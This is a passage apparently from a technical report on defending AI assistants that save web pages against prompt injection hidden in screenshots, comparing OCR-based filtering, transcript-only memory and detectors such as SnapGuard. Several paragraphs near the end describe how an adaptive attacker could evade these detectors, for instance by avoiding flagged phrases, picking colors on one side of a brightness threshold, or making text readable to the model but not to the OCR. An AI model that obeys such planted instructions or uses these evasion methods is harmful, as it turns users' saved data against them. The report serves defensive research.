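An assistant that saves pages for later use can avoid showing the model the image at all. A program transcribes the screenshot, applies Unicode normalization, searches the result for suspicious phrases and stores only the text. In a later session, the model receives exactly the string that the filter checked. Image-scaling and pixel noise attacks can't reach the model then, because no image is stored.

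The choice of OCR program matters because a vision-language model that transcribes the image can itself follow the instruction or respond to the noise, and whatever it writes goes into memory. A conventional program such as Tesseract cannot follow instructions, though it can misread letters.

The drawback is that a model may obey transcripts much more often than page images, as Liu and colleagues found with Qwen. An assistant should therefore not store everything that a sensitive OCR program finds.

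Comparing readers can avoid this problem if the program stores only the words in $L$, those that a person would probably have seen, instead of raising an alarm about the words in $S \setminus L$. In the hotel example, the memory would contain the heading and the sign, but neither of the planted sentences. The comparison would then resemble text normalization, which also deletes hidden material whether or not it is malicious. If the program made a mistake, the user would lose a footnote about the city tax, not access to the whole page, so a false-alarm rate of several percent would be far less of a problem. The program could also keep the doubtful words in a separate field that the user can open and the model never receives. This design follows from the comparison, but no experiment described here has tested it.

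Visible instructions would still enter the store, so the phrase search would have to catch them. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can imitate the markers that separate data from instructions in text, which is why their defense turns text into images. An assistant could combine the two approaches by cleaning and storing the transcript, then rendering it as a plain black-on-white image when the model needs it. This would provide some of the modality gap's protection without using the original pixels, but it would also introduce the copying errors and extra processing that come with rendered text.

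A transcript leaves out much of what a page shows. The assistant could not tell a user which room had the balcony, because the transcript omits the photograph. A chart becomes a few axis labels, and a table may lose its columns. If the page crosses out an old price and prints a new one beside it, the transcript may list both without showing which applies. A model could fill these gaps by describing each picture, but it would have to look at the pixels, which would again expose it to hidden text.

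The method therefore suits saved articles, receipts and letters, where most of the information is in the words. It doesn't suit an agent operating a browser, because OCR can locate a word on the screen but can't determine what an unlabeled icon does or whether a button is grayed out.

### Results on the four tests

The table applies the four tests to a comparison that raises alarms and to a store that keeps only the visible words.

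| Test | Comparing readings to raise an alarm | Storing only the visible words |
|---|---|---|
| Same input as the model | Partly: OCR can read the same pixels but may miss words that the model reads | Yes: the model receives the text that the filter checked |
| Decision by rule | Yes with conventional OCR and a fixed limit; no if a language model reads or judges | The same |
| Legitimate content unharmed | No so far: false alarms on 6% to 14% of harmless screenshots in the SnapGuard and BrowseSafe++ tests | Faint words, pictures and layout are lost |
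| Resistance to an adaptive attack | Not tested for faint text | Not tested; visible instructions still get through |

The first test also requires the OCR program to read the image at the size the model will receive. Otherwise the comparison may flag small letters that are unreadable at that size, or miss an instruction that appears only when the image is shrunk.

Adaptive attacks are the largest gap in the evidence. Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on images with added random noise, and its F1 score stayed at about 0.8. That test imitates poor screenshots rather than an attacker who targets the detector's rules. Without access to the assistant's model, someone who knew how SnapGuard works could avoid the phrases it looks for, choose two colors on the same side of its brightness threshold, and use a page with enough detail to pass its smoothness check.

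Text defenses have a poor record against adaptive attackers. Chen and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by Nasr, Carlini and others in which adaptive text attacks succeeded against every combination of model and defense tested. ScaleGuard, which compares image readings, has undergone a partly adaptive test with one round of retraining.

An attacker can keep text out of $S \setminus L$ in two ways. The first is to write text that the assistant's model can read but the sensitive OCR program can't, so the words never enter $S$. Defenders can respond by adding more readers, but this produces more OCR errors and takes more time. The second way is to make the text just clear enough for the limited reader, so the words are in both sets. An attentive person could then read the text too, so the attacker has to rely on the user not looking at that part of the page.
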